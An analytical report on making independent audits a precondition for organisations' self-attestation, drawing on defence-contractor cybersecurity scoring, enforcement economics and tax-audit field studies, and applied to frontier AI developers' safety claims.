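# Independent audits as a condition for self-attestation in AI safety governance

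## Self-attestation, independent audit and the order in which they come

Regulators and large buyers often let organisations report on their own safety or security, because inspecting them all would cost too much. Under an audit precondition, the regulator or buyer accepts an organisation's report only if that organisation has recently passed an independent audit. US agencies have tried roughly similar rules for importers and defence suppliers. The question now is whether to apply such a rule to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, since outsiders can check little of what these companies publish about safety.

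One case shows how inaccurate a self-report can be. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the US Department of Defense a score of 104 for the security of its computer systems. The scale runs from -203 to 110 and measures how fully a company has implemented the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the right score was -142, which was 246 points lower. The company did not correct the score in the Department's records until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. It later admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports in *Latest FCA Cybersecurity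 Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* that the company had failed to implement 78 per cent of the required measures.

The Department's grounds for believing the score of 104 were the company's word and the threat of penalties under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly bill it on false grounds. A trade-press commentary, ITPro's *CMMC phase 2 Is suspended. The liability it created for MSPs isn't* (2026), puts the penalties at $14,308 to $28,619 per false claim plus triple damages, and adds that many of these cases start with a whistleblower. In this case, according to Foley & Lardner, the company's own head of security brought the suit, and the settlement gives the whistleblower $851,000. The threat of punishment did have an effect, but the correction came 29 months after the score.

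*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), by two officials at the US standards institute NIST, explains that buyers and regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration when a false one would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist, or when a faulty product can be taken off the market. Only the penalties condition was clearly met in MORSECORP's case. Nobody can recall stolen defence data, although Foley & Lardner note that the settlement mentions no actual breach.

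### Who checks and who vouches

A self-assessment is an organisation's own check of whether it meets a set of requirements. A self-attestation is its formal statement to a regulator, a buyer or the public that it does meet them. A company may assess itself carefully and then overstate the results in its attestation, or it may sign an attestation without having done any real assessment.

The international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), uses "attestation" for any statement that the requirements have been shown to be met, whoever issues it. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration if the organisation itself issues it and a certification if an independent body does. They also warn that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. Any legal force MORSECORP's score had came from its contracts and the False Claims Act.

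ISO/IEC sort the people who check into three parties:

- The first party is the organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself under assessment.
- The second party has a user's interest in it. Buyers belong here, and so do regulators who act to protect consumers or the public.
- The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

An outsider who works on an organisation's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party, so many "external reviews" are first-party checks. The Department of Justice calls MORSECORP's consultant a third party, but if the company hired and directed the consultant, as seems likely, ISO/IEC would class the work as a first-party check. The consultant notified the company, but the buyer's record did not change.

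Carnahan and Phelps quote an older ISO/IEC definition that made independence part of what an audit is. The 2020 edition requires only an objective evaluation against requirements set beforehand, and it counts internal audits as audits. The term "independent audit" is therefore used here for an examination against stated criteria by a body that has no stake in the result and can see evidence the public cannot. Government inspectors can meet this definition even though ISO/IEC would often class them as second parties, because a customs agency, for example, wants an accurate finding about an importer and gains nothing from a favorable one.

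Access belongs in the definition because independence alone does not enable an examiner to judge risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observe that company insiders have the necessary access but lack credibility, while outsiders who may be credible often lack that access.

An affirmation is a senior official's signed statement, made between audits, that the organisation still complies. eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions*, which lists the US defence programme's terms in federal regulation, describes an "affirming official" who is responsible for the company's compliance and has the authority to affirm that it continues. An affirmation is also a self-attestation, but a named person makes it, and where an audit has come first, that person is vouching that nothing important has lapsed since.

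### Four arrangements

A regulator or buyer can combine self-attestation and audit in four ways, and US agencies have used or planned all of them.

The simplest arrangement is self-attestation alone. For example, a defence supplier that holds only basic contract information checks itself against 15 requirements and posts the result. The federal definitions do not provide for any outside assessment at that level.

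Under a second arrangement, the buyer accepts self-attestations and reviews some of them afterwards. Suppliers with more sensitive information have been in this position since 13 July 2026, when the Department of Defense (by then rebranded the Department of War) suspended its plan for outside certification. Its buying offices may now require only self-assessments, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) reports that the Department will still run selected government-led assessments. In the most thorough kind, officials start from the supplier's own assessment, then review its documents and ask it to demonstrate its controls.

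A third design allows either self-assessment or a certification assessment. The Department's certification programme, as written, did this. Under the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contracting officer could make an award on a current assessment of either kind, depending on the level the contract required. The buyer's control over this choice matters because, if suppliers could choose, those with the most to hide would have a strong reason to assess themselves.

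In the fourth arrangement, an organisation must first pass an audit and may then attest for itself for a period afterwards. US Customs announced a similar arrangement in a Federal Register (2012) notice. For twelve months after the audit report, an importer that had passed a full customs audit could join a self-assessment programme without further review if it met some other conditions and drew up a plan for testing itself. The Department of Homeland Security has described that programme as self-governance in exchange for less government oversight.

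This last arrangement is the audit precondition, and few regimes have it in pure form. In the pure form, nobody may self-attest without a passed audit, and the right to do so ends with the audit's validity period, which lasts until enough time has passed, or enough has changed, that the audit no longer supports the statement. Customs was less strict, since importers could enter through either an audit or an application review. The defence programme would have come close for suppliers that needed certification, with an outside assessment followed by a senior official's affirmations, but the Department stopped the general introduction of those assessments four months before it was due. In October 2026 a task force outlined steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Much of the evidence about audit preconditions therefore has to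 come from regimes that only partly resemble one.

### Error and deceit

Overstatement is the amount by which a self-report exceeds what an audit finds. This amount does not show whether the organisation made a mistake or lied. MORSECORP's score of 104 could have started as either. The government alleged that the company knew it was breaking its contracts, but the facts the company admitted do not explain how anyone arrived at 104. There is no such doubt about the period from July 2022, because the company had the -142 result by then and left the old score in place for eleven more months. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *For Better or MORSE* (2025) that this failure to update made the settlement the first of its kind under the False Claims Act.

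Honest error is probably common. MeriTalk's *Report Finds Defense Contractors Unprepared for CMMC Compliance* (2026) describes a survey of 273 defence contractors that Kiteworks, a cybersecurity company, conducted in the days after the July 2026 suspension. Ninety-six per cent were confident that their self-attested score would hold up under review, but only 60 per cent reported having a current score on file, so at least 36 per cent were confident about a score that was out of date or missing. Respondents who were "very confident" that they understood the suspension and those who were "somewhat confident" both averaged 2.48 out of 4 on questions about it. This pattern looks more like confusion than fraud, although Kiteworks sells compliance products and has an interest in finding contractors unready, and a survey cannot show that any given score is wrong.

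An audit affects the two problems differently. A company that has misread a requirement can learn from the auditor what it demands, and its self-assessments should then improve, possibly for years, even if nobody checks them. A company that lies already knows the true state of its systems, so it has nothing to learn from the auditor, but it might be restrained by the expectation that someone will compare its statement with the evidence. After a single audit, that deterrent could fade within a few months unless the company believes the auditors will return.

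Detecting deception also requires a more thorough audit than detecting mistakes. An auditor looking for mistakes can start from the records the company provides, but an auditor looking for deception has to check whether those records are complete and genuine. Brundage and colleagues include this distinction in their four assurance levels for AI companies. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the authors judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits of AI developers are therefore currently better suited to finding errors than to ruling out deception.

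### Better reports or different reporters

An audit precondition can also improve the reports a regulator receives without making any company more honest. Suppose ten companies submit self-reports and four of them overstate. The regulator then starts requiring an audit first, and three of those four fail it or never apply. The regulator now receives seven reports, one of them false. The share of false reports has dropped from 40 per cent to 14, though no company has changed what it says. Suppose instead that all ten pass, and that three of the four correct their reports because of what the auditors taught them or might find next time. One report in ten is then false. The regulator could not tell selection from changed behaviour by looking only at the accepted reports. It would have to follow the same companies from before the audit to after it, and count the ones that dropped out.

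Which of the two is at work matters for policy. Selection may be enough for a buyer, who can choose among the companies that remain. It is less useful to a regulator worried about harm to the public, because a company that stays out of the scheme can keep operating unless the law also stops it from selling or deploying its product, and the regulator loses even its self-report. The precondition may also shut out honest companies that cannot find or afford an auditor.

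Brundage and colleagues argue that careful AI developers spend more on safety while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money, so buyers who cannot tell them apart end up rewarding the less careful companies. Audits would let buyers see the difference. But they also worry that if only some developers take part, those developers will bear the cost of auditing while the public stays exposed to the companies with the weakest safety practices.

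Changed behaviour can mean more accurate reporting or better security. MORSECORP could have closed its 246-point gap by reporting -142 or by putting the missing controls in place. Either step would have made the score accurate, but only adding the controls would have made the data safer. Brundage and colleagues hope for something like better security when they suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger protections earlier.

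### What frontier developers vouch for today

Frontier developers ask the public, their customers and governments to take four main kinds of statement largely on trust.

AI developers state what their models can do, in particular whether a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Much of this appears in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks. System cards often cite outside tests as well as the developer's own, but Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some models are never released outside the company, so people who test public products cannot test them.

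Developers also make claims about the strength of their safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. There is some evidence that self-assessment misses problems with these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. The developers seem to have missed these problems through honest error, which an outside check can help correct.

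Claims about the security of model weights most closely resemble MORSECORP's score. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Protecting them consists largely of access controls and other computer security, which auditors in other industries routinely examine. Developers have good reasons to keep the details private. Nobody can call back a stolen copy, so weight security is a poor fit for the conditions under which Carnahan and Phelps would expect a supplier's own declaration to suffice.

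Finally, MORSECORP measured itself against a standard written by a government institute, on a scale set by the Department of Defense, whereas AI developers attest that they comply with safety frameworks they wrote themselves. These published frameworks set out how developers will test models and what they will do at given levels of risk. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with the company's own policies. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) surveys proposals for outside assessment from legislators, officials and companies. The Center cautions that evaluations of AI systems often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Without an agreed scale,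 nobody can yet quantify a frontier developer's overstatement the way the consultant in effect did for MORSECORP.

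## How an earlier audit could make a self-report more honest

A company that knows its true score and is thinking of reporting a higher one stands to gain some amount G, for instance the profit on contracts it would otherwise lose. With probability p, someone catches the overstatement. The company then pays a penalty F and loses the right to assess itself, which is worth V to it. On average, overstating costs p(F + V), so a company that cares only about money reports honestly when

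p(F + V) ≥ G.

This extends a rule that economists have applied to law-breaking since Gary Becker's work in 1968. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) sets out a version for polluters, in which a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection.

The formula covers only deceit, since neither F nor V affects honest mistakes in a company's report. It also overstates how calculating companies are. Heyes points out that when economists fit models of reporting behaviour to data and then set every enforcement measure to zero, the models still predict some honest reporting.

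A regulator could try to get honest reports by relying only on the fine, F, but the law often caps fines, and no company can pay more than it owns. Heyes cites evidence that large US firms have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which protects the rest of the business. Higher fines also give a company more reason to hire lawyers and contest them, and in some of the models he surveys this makes compliance worse. Taking away the right to self-assess is not limited by legal caps or the company's assets, because the regulator does not have to collect any money.

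### What the audit changes

If nobody has audited a company, a buyer has little to compare its self-reported score of 104 with. An audit supplies a baseline, a dated list of the requirements the company met and missed. If the company met 70 of 110 requirements in March and claims 108 in June, the buyer can ask what it installed in between. Kasper and Rablen (2023) make a similar point about tax in *Tax compliance after an audit*. When a tax authority audits someone, it learns enough about their finances to judge what they are likely to earn in the near future.

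The baseline loses its value as the company replaces equipment, software and staff. After two years, a gap between the audit and the latest report could be a lie or could reflect real improvements. A simple way to write this is

p(t) = p0 + (p1 − p0)e^(−kt),

where t is the time since the audit, p1 is the chance of detection just after it, and k is the speed at which the audit's advantage fades. The floor, p0, is the chance of detection with no audit to draw on. It comes from whistleblowers, security breaches and occasional checks.

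To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let G = 100, F = 500, p0 = 0.05, p1 = 0.40 and k = 0.5 a year, so half of the audit's advantage is gone after about 17 months. Without an audit, overstating earns the company 100 and costs it 0.05 × 500 = 25 on average. Just after an audit, the average cost is 0.40 × 500 = 200.

If the right to self-assess is worth nothing (V = 0), honesty is worthwhile while p is at least 100/500, or 0.20. Solving p(t) = 0.20 gives t = 2 ln(0.35/0.15), about 1.7 years. If V = 300, p only needs to be at least 100/800, or 0.125, and honesty is worthwhile for 2 ln(0.35/0.075), about 3.1 years.

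On a three-year audit cycle, the company with V = 0 would therefore profit from overstating during about the last 16 months before the next audit. Suppose one of its officials signs an affirmation every year. After one year, the expected loss from a false affirmation is 131, so the official has reason to be truthful. After two years, it is 89, which is less than the gain. The company with V = 300 stays honest for the whole cycle, but with only a month to spare.

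| Illustration | Years honesty pays, V = 0 | Years honesty pays, V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Deeper audit (p1 = 0.60) | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Shallower audit (p1 = 0.20) | 0 | 1.4 |
| Systems change twice as fast (k = 1) | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Fine doubled (F = 1,000) | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| No detection except through the audit (p0 = 0) | 1.4 | 2.3 |

How fast the systems change matters as much as the audit itself. A three-year audit cycle can be enough, but only if the right to self-assess is valuable enough (worth at least 281 with the starting values) or something else keeps p high between audits.

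The value of keeping the right to self-assess, V, probably depends on whether a company expects to pass its next audit. A company that expects to pass would lose years of self-assessment if it were caught in a false report. But one that expects to fail will lose the right at the audit anyway, so being caught would take away only the months until then, and the threat does less to deter it from hiding problems.

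The approach of the next audit could make a self-report more honest, provided the auditor also examines earlier statements. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a 1993 experiment by Alm and colleagues that compared auditing people's past years with auditing their future years after a random audit caught them. Participants complied less when the extra audits covered future years, because they could cheat until caught and then behave until those audits ended. Cason and Gangadharan add that auditors can't look back where nobody can check the old data, as with past emissions. For computer security, the company therefore has to keep its logs and records of earlier configurations.

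### Proving that the company knew

Heyes (1994) notes that an inspection may reveal a violation without yielding enough evidence for a penalty. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, as the False Claims Act does, a company that falsely reported compliance can say it misread the requirement. It will struggle to make that defense if its managers had already received an audit report listing the requirement as unmet.

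Suppose that half of all false statements come to light, and that in 40 per cent of those cases the government can prove that the company knew its statement was false. The chance of a penalty is then 20 per cent. If an audit report raises the chance of proof to 80 per cent, the chance of a penalty doubles to 40 per cent, even though no more false statements come to light. In MORSECORP's case, the consultant's result of -142 made knowledge easier to prove in this way.

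The same report can also protect a company. If the auditor passed a control that was missing, the company can cite the pass as its reason for claiming the control. This matters under a strict audit precondition, because the reports on companies that passed may record few failures for a prosecutor to use. The legal effect will be stronger if the auditor also records the shortcomings that the company fixed in order to pass, but companies will have an interest in hearing about those by phone so that there is no written record.

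### Harrington's model: light inspection as a reward

The economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why US firms mostly obeyed pollution rules that the authorities hardly enforced. Heyes repeats his figures for Connecticut, where officials recorded an average of 800 violations a year and imposed 21 penalties, averaging $221 each. Harrington argued in 1988 that a regulator can use how it will treat a firm in the future as both a reward and a threat.

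In his model the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the lenient group and fines violations there lightly or not at all. It inspects the strict group more often and fines violations more heavily. If inspectors catch a firm in the lenient group violating the rules, the regulator moves it to the strict group. The firm can return only if a later inspection finds it in compliance, and even then it returns only with some probability.

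Cason and Gangadharan's numbers show how this can work. Compliance costs 200 a period. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 per cent and the fine is 300, so a violation costs 150 on average, and a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But a compliant firm that is inspected has a 90 per cent chance of moving to the lenient group, where the chance of inspection is 20 per cent and the fine is 50, so a violation costs only 10 on average. If a firm starts in the strict group and values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, its total expected cost is about 877 if it complies in the strict group and violates in the lenient one, compared with 1,500 if it always violates. The firm therefore complies in the strict group even though complying costs more than the expected fine, an effect that economists call leverage.

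This is a weaker argument for the audit precondition than it appears, because the firm violates the rules once it has earned the lighter treatment. With these numbers, it is in violation about 69 per cent of the time and complies only while under strict inspection.

The threat of going back to the strict group does not stop the firm from cheating in the lenient one, because inspections in this model cost the firm nothing. A firm that always complied would pay 200 a period in either group, so it would have nothing to fear from the transfer, as Friesen (2001) points out in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. The lenient group is attractive only because cheating costs little there.

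An audit precondition can do better only if V consists of something an honest company values. If self-assessment saves a company an assessor's fees and months of delay, losing the right to it hurts the company whether or not it meant to cheat. But if the main attraction is that nobody checks the company's claims, Harrington's model is probably the better guide, and companies will behave well for the audit and then overstate in their self-reports.

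Friesen also shows that sorting firms into groups saves inspections only if the regulator will accept less than full compliance. In her own design, which needs fewer inspections, the regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group, where all firms violate. A buyer that needs every attestation to be true cannot use either scheme as it stands.

The model makes the strong assumptions that firms know the odds they face, inspections never err, and the regulator knows what compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, finds that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and their costs being known. High compliance with low fines does not by itself show that Harrington was right, because the regulator may instead be overlooking violations in some areas in exchange for compliance in others,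 as Heyes and Rickman suggest in *Regulatory dealing*. It is also unclear whether a regulator should concentrate on firms with bad records. Shimshack and Ward (2019) question whether one with limited resources should punish a frequent violator's next offence more harshly than an occasional violator's.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who played for about $13 each. In the strict group, when compliance cost 200, raising the chance of return to the lenient group from 10 to 90 per cent should have cut violations from 100 per cent to zero, but it cut them only from 49 to 37 per cent. In the lenient group, students violated 73 to 93 per cent of the time wherever the model predicted violation. Leverage had only a weak effect, while the prediction that firms cheat once they have earned light treatment was much more accurate.

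### Kaplow and Shavell's model: a price for owning up

In Harrington's model, firms don't report their own violations, so the regulator learns of them only through inspections. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the option for rule-breakers to report themselves. The regulator sets a fixed, lower sanction for those who do and continues to investigate everyone else.

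A violator facing a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 500 would pay 100 on average, so it will report itself if the fine for doing so is slightly under 100. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, so the deterrent remains, but the regulator no longer has to find the violators that come forward. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

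For this to work, violators have to know that they have broken the rule. The regulator has to maintain a real chance of catching those who stay silent and honour the lower sanction. Self-reporting in this model therefore depends on enforcement and cannot replace it. Heyes describes a related model by Malik (1993) in which regulators need to audit firms less often when firms report on themselves, but have to punish them more often.

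In a self-attestation regime, a company owns up by correcting its score. In the illustration with V = 0, ignoring any contracts the company would lose with a lower score, it would pay up to 200 just after an audit to correct a false score and be safe. After three years it would pay only up to 64, because its chance of getting away with the false score has improved. An audit therefore makes an offer of leniency more attractive for a while, and a regulator that wants corrections late in the cycle has to charge less for them.

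The offer can fail if the regulator withdraws the right to self-assess from companies that correct themselves. With V = 300, staying silent after three years costs the company 102 on average, while correcting itself would cost at least 300. Heyes reports a similar result from Livernois and McKenna (1999), who model a firm whose pollution-control machine has stopped working. If the fine for a breakdown is too high, firms stop reporting breakdowns, and more machines stay broken. Under an audit precondition, companies should therefore keep the right to self-assess if they correct themselves promptly, and lose it if someone else catches them.

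### How an audit could make reports worse

A company's own estimate of p is what deters it, and an audit might lower that estimate. Tax researchers call this the bomb-crater effect. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in *Misperception of chance and loss repair*, trace the name to Mittone (2006), who compared taxpayers to soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to fall in the same place. Likewise, taxpayers who have just had an audit think another is unlikely, so they cheat. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties* (2020), a paper on random audits in Norway, uses the term "approval effect" for the broader possibility that an audit makes people think the authority is less likely to detect later evasion.

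The soldiers' reasoning is mistaken if audits are random but correct if they follow a published three-year cycle, so the objection is more serious for audit preconditions than for tax.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the effect depends on how auditors choose their targets. Kasper and Rablen had 273 people in Vienna report income over 25 or 30 rounds and paid them for accurate estimates of their audit risk. When everyone faced a known 10 per cent chance of an audit, both the estimates and the reported income fell after an audit. When the audits went to the tenth of participants who reported least, compliance rose afterwards. Once the researchers corrected for people whose reports were already at the top or bottom of the range, reported income rose in the random case too. Kasper and Alm, in *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist*, found no drop in compliance after an audit. A regulator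 can therefore answer much of this objection by letting suspicious reports trigger an early audit and making some audits unannounced.

Unannounced checks at different intervals after an audit could test whether the objection is right. If companies overstate because they feel safe after an audit, overstatement should be greatest in the first months and shrink as the next audit approaches. If the fading baseline is the cause, overstatement should start low and grow.

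If companies must pass an audit before they can self-attest, the closest comparison is with taxpayers whom auditors found to be honest. In a working paper, Kasper and Alm reported that these taxpayers were substantially less compliant in their next declaration. However, Kasper and Rablen cite work by the same pair in which people declared less after a full declaration whether or not they had been audited. To attribute such a decline to the audit, a regulator would have to compare companies that passed with equally honest companies that had not been audited.

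An audit can also show a company what auditors miss. If a serious gap goes unnoticed, the company has good reason to lower its estimate of p, perhaps below its pre-audit level. *Audits, audit effectiveness, and post-audit tax compliance* (Kasper and Alm, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income auditors detected. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it.

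Companies can go further and make themselves harder to inspect. Heyes calls this investing in "uninspectability", and his examples include idle but clean areas of a plant kept to fill an inspector's sample. In his model, more thorough inspections push firms towards transparent equipment, while more frequent ones push them away from it, so he recommends inspecting more thoroughly and less often than standard models suggest. This conflicts with the case for short audit cycles. A regulator with a limited budget would probably do better to keep full audits thorough and run small, unpredictable checks between them on requirements that the last auditor did not sample.

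Those checks would also test the objection. If companies have learned where auditors do not look, overstatement should grow after the audit on the unsampled requirements and stay low on the others. Evidence for the objection would have to include that growth, because a gap between the two groups could also appear if companies had only learned more about the requirements their auditors discussed with them.

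The people who receive the reports may also become less careful. A buyer who sees that a supplier has passed an audit may stop asking for documents, and over time "passed" can come to mean only that nobody has checked since. Heyes warns that "compliant" is almost always a default label in environmental statistics. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, that only 3 per cent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually met them.

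In the illustration, this lowers p0. If all detection other than through the audit disappears, honesty remains the supplier's better option for 2.3 years instead of 3.1 when V = 300, so a three-year audit cycle is too long. Whistleblowers make a total loss of other detection unlikely, and a buyer who checks audited suppliers less can spend the time on the others. But buyers can safely make this saving only if they keep a minimum number of random checks on suppliers that have passed. If the problem arose, buyers' records would show fewer enquiries after an audit and longer delays in discovering false statements from audited suppliers than from unaudited ones.

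## What field studies show about audits and later self-reports

The best evidence on whether an audit makes later self-reports more honest comes from tax audits. Millions of people report their own income every year, and some tax authorities audit a few of them at random. Random selection matters because auditors normally choose people whose returns look odd, and someone who has had an odd year will often have a more ordinary one next, even without an audit.

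Most of these studies can show whether people reported more after an audit. Checking whether they reported accurately would require a second audit, and researchers rarely have enough of those.

### Random audits of individual taxpayers

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The audits and the letters each raised the income that people reported themselves. Neither changed third-party-reported income, which employers, banks and other payers also report to the tax authority.

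The letters help to separate deterrence from the other effects of an audit. A letter cannot teach people a rule they have misread, and it gives the authority no baseline to compare with the next return. Reports still changed, so expecting an audit is probably enough to change what people report. The literature review in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, an Italian study, describes the effect on total income as positive but modest.

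The Danish researchers could follow people for only one year, because tax authorities are unwilling to leave a control group unaudited for longer. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, avoided this limit by using UK data. Between 1998/99 and 2008/09, the UK tax authority randomly selected more than 53,000 returns for audit, without telling the taxpayers that the choice was random. Auditors asked for documents by letter, then telephoned, and finally visited if still not satisfied. For each person selected, the researchers drew six others whom the authority could have selected but did not.

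About a third of the people selected for an audit never had one, mostly because local offices were too busy. If the offices skipped the easy cases, comparing audited with unaudited people would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared everyone selected with everyone not selected, and scaled up the difference to account for the missing audits.

The auditors found that 36 per cent of people had underpaid, by £2,314 on average, so the average audit brought in £826. Over the following five years, each audited person also reported about £1,230 more tax than they would have otherwise. In the published version of the study, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 per cent of an audit's revenue to this change in later reports.

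The effect peaked two years after the audited tax year and was close to zero by the eighth. The peak came late partly because audits were slow. Auditors finished an average of 14 months after people filed their returns, so most people had filed their next return before they knew the result.

This is strong evidence about reporting but weaker evidence about honesty, because the authority re-audited too few of these people for the researchers to see whether the later returns were correct.

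Advani and colleagues also compared the errors that auditors found in the two countries:

| Type of income | Income unreported, Denmark | Income unreported, UK | People non-compliant, Denmark | People non-compliant, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The UK sample contains only people who have to file a return, such as the self-employed and landlords, so some of the difference between the countries may come from who was sampled. In both countries, far more self-employment income than wages went unreported. When employers separately reported the same income, people in the UK still made errors on their returns, but smaller ones. A regulator that can get the same fact from a second source may therefore gain more from doing so than from a past audit.

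### Why the effect fades

The UK effect faded at different speeds for different kinds of income. Three years after the peak, audited taxpayers reported about as much self-employment and dividend income as those not selected for audit. For pension income, 80 per cent of the effect remained after six years.

Advani and colleagues use this pattern to choose between three explanations. If the audit had changed people's beliefs about the penalty, the effect should have been permanent, because nothing later would change those beliefs back. If it had changed their beliefs about the chance of detection, the effect should have faded equally fast for every kind of income. Only the third explanation, that the authority learned from the audit what the person really earned, predicts the observed pattern. A pension hardly changes from year to year, so the authority can use an old figure to check a new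 return, whereas an old figure for a sole trader's profits soon becomes useless.

The individual estimates are imprecise, so the researchers also looked at people with more than one kind of income. In eight of ten comparisons, the audit's effect faded faster for the less stable kind. If stability and fading were unrelated, eight or more comparisons would come out this way about 5.5 per cent of the time.

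The researchers considered whether people's behaviour had changed rather than their reporting. For example, people may have sold shares to pay their tax bills and so received less in dividends. At the peak, people with dividends reported £414 more of them, which implies at least £4,140 of hidden shares if shares pay no more than 10 per cent a year. A person would need to sell all of these only after evading tax for at least fifteen years and then receiving the maximum fine. They think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

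The UK results support the incentive model's idea of a fading baseline. They also suggest that much of the response was deterrence. Someone who learns from an auditor that an expense is not deductible should remember it, so if the audits had only corrected honest mistakes, their effect should have lasted longer than three years.

American evidence is similar. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) studied random audits of individuals by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between 2006 and 2009. Audited people paid substantially more tax in the following years, but those with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour. The literature review in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* puts the rise at 0.4 per cent for wages over three years and 7.5 per cent for self-employment income.

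DeBacker and colleagues also report that audits had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers. Audits may therefore have less effect in a regime aimed at large companies with legal departments, which are presumably more sophisticated still.

### People who pass and people who fail

A regulator considering an audit precondition needs to know how passing an audit affects later reports. This is hard to measure because a random control group includes both people who would have passed and people who would have failed. Comparing that group with people who did pass mixes the effect of the audit with the difference between honest and dishonest people.

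Advani and colleagues avoid this by comparing people who had passed an audit with people who would pass one in a later year. The authority chose the year at random, so the two groups should be alike. The researchers make the same comparison for people whose returns contained errors.

On average, those who passed did not change their reports. Those with errors became more likely to report higher tax than before the audit, and four years later they were still 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to do so. They responded whether or not they had received a penalty. In the Norwegian random audits mentioned earlier, people whom auditors had found non-compliant also complied better for six years, although the authority imposed no penalties.

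A company that passes its audit at the first attempt will probably go on reporting as it did before, so for such companies the audit precondition works by selection. Encouragingly, the field results give no sign that people who pass an audit start to report less, as honest taxpayers did in one laboratory study. Most of the gain in honesty should come from companies that fail, correct their faults and then pass, since they resemble the taxpayers whose errors the auditors found. A regulator would lose that gain if it permanently excluded every company that failed.

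### Companies after an audit

The evidence on companies is more mixed. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that US corporations became gradually more aggressive about tax for a few years after an audit and then sharply less so. They think this is consistent with companies continually revising their estimate of the risk of another audit.

*The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013), a set of conference slides on the same project, uses about eight million company tax returns from 1996 to 2009, of which about 250,000 were linked to an audit. It measures each company's effective tax rate, roughly the tax it pays as a share of its earnings. Audited companies went about 3.9 years between audits and seemed to anticipate the next one to some degree. This is consistent with companies feeling safe just after an audit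 and growing careful as the next one approaches.

The slides also show how selection can make audits look successful. In the raw data, companies with audits paid higher effective tax rates, but large companies both pay higher rates and get more audits. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, audits were associated with lower rates.

The IRS did not choose these companies at random, and a lower effective tax rate can come from lawful planning as well as false reporting. The study shows that their effective tax rates fell, but not that the companies became less honest.

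In a study described on ProMarket, by contrast, companies reduced their tax avoidance after an audit began and kept it lower for at least three years after the audit ended. The effect was stronger when several tax authorities audited a company at once.

The two studies may disagree partly because they use different baselines. DeBacker and colleagues compare each company's later tax rate with its rate before the audit closed, while the researchers on ProMarket compare it with the rate two years before the audit opened. If a company pays extra tax during the audit and its rate then falls partway back, it will look more aggressive by the first comparison and less aggressive by the second.

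Studies from other countries do not settle the matter:

- In Finland, companies reported more taxable profit immediately after an audit and for at least five years afterwards, according to VATT's *New study* (2024), a press release from an economic research institute. A third of the revenue from audits came from these later reports.
- In Chile, Agostini (2025), in *Small Firms' Response to Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, found the largest effects among the very smallest firms, and they lasted no more than a year.
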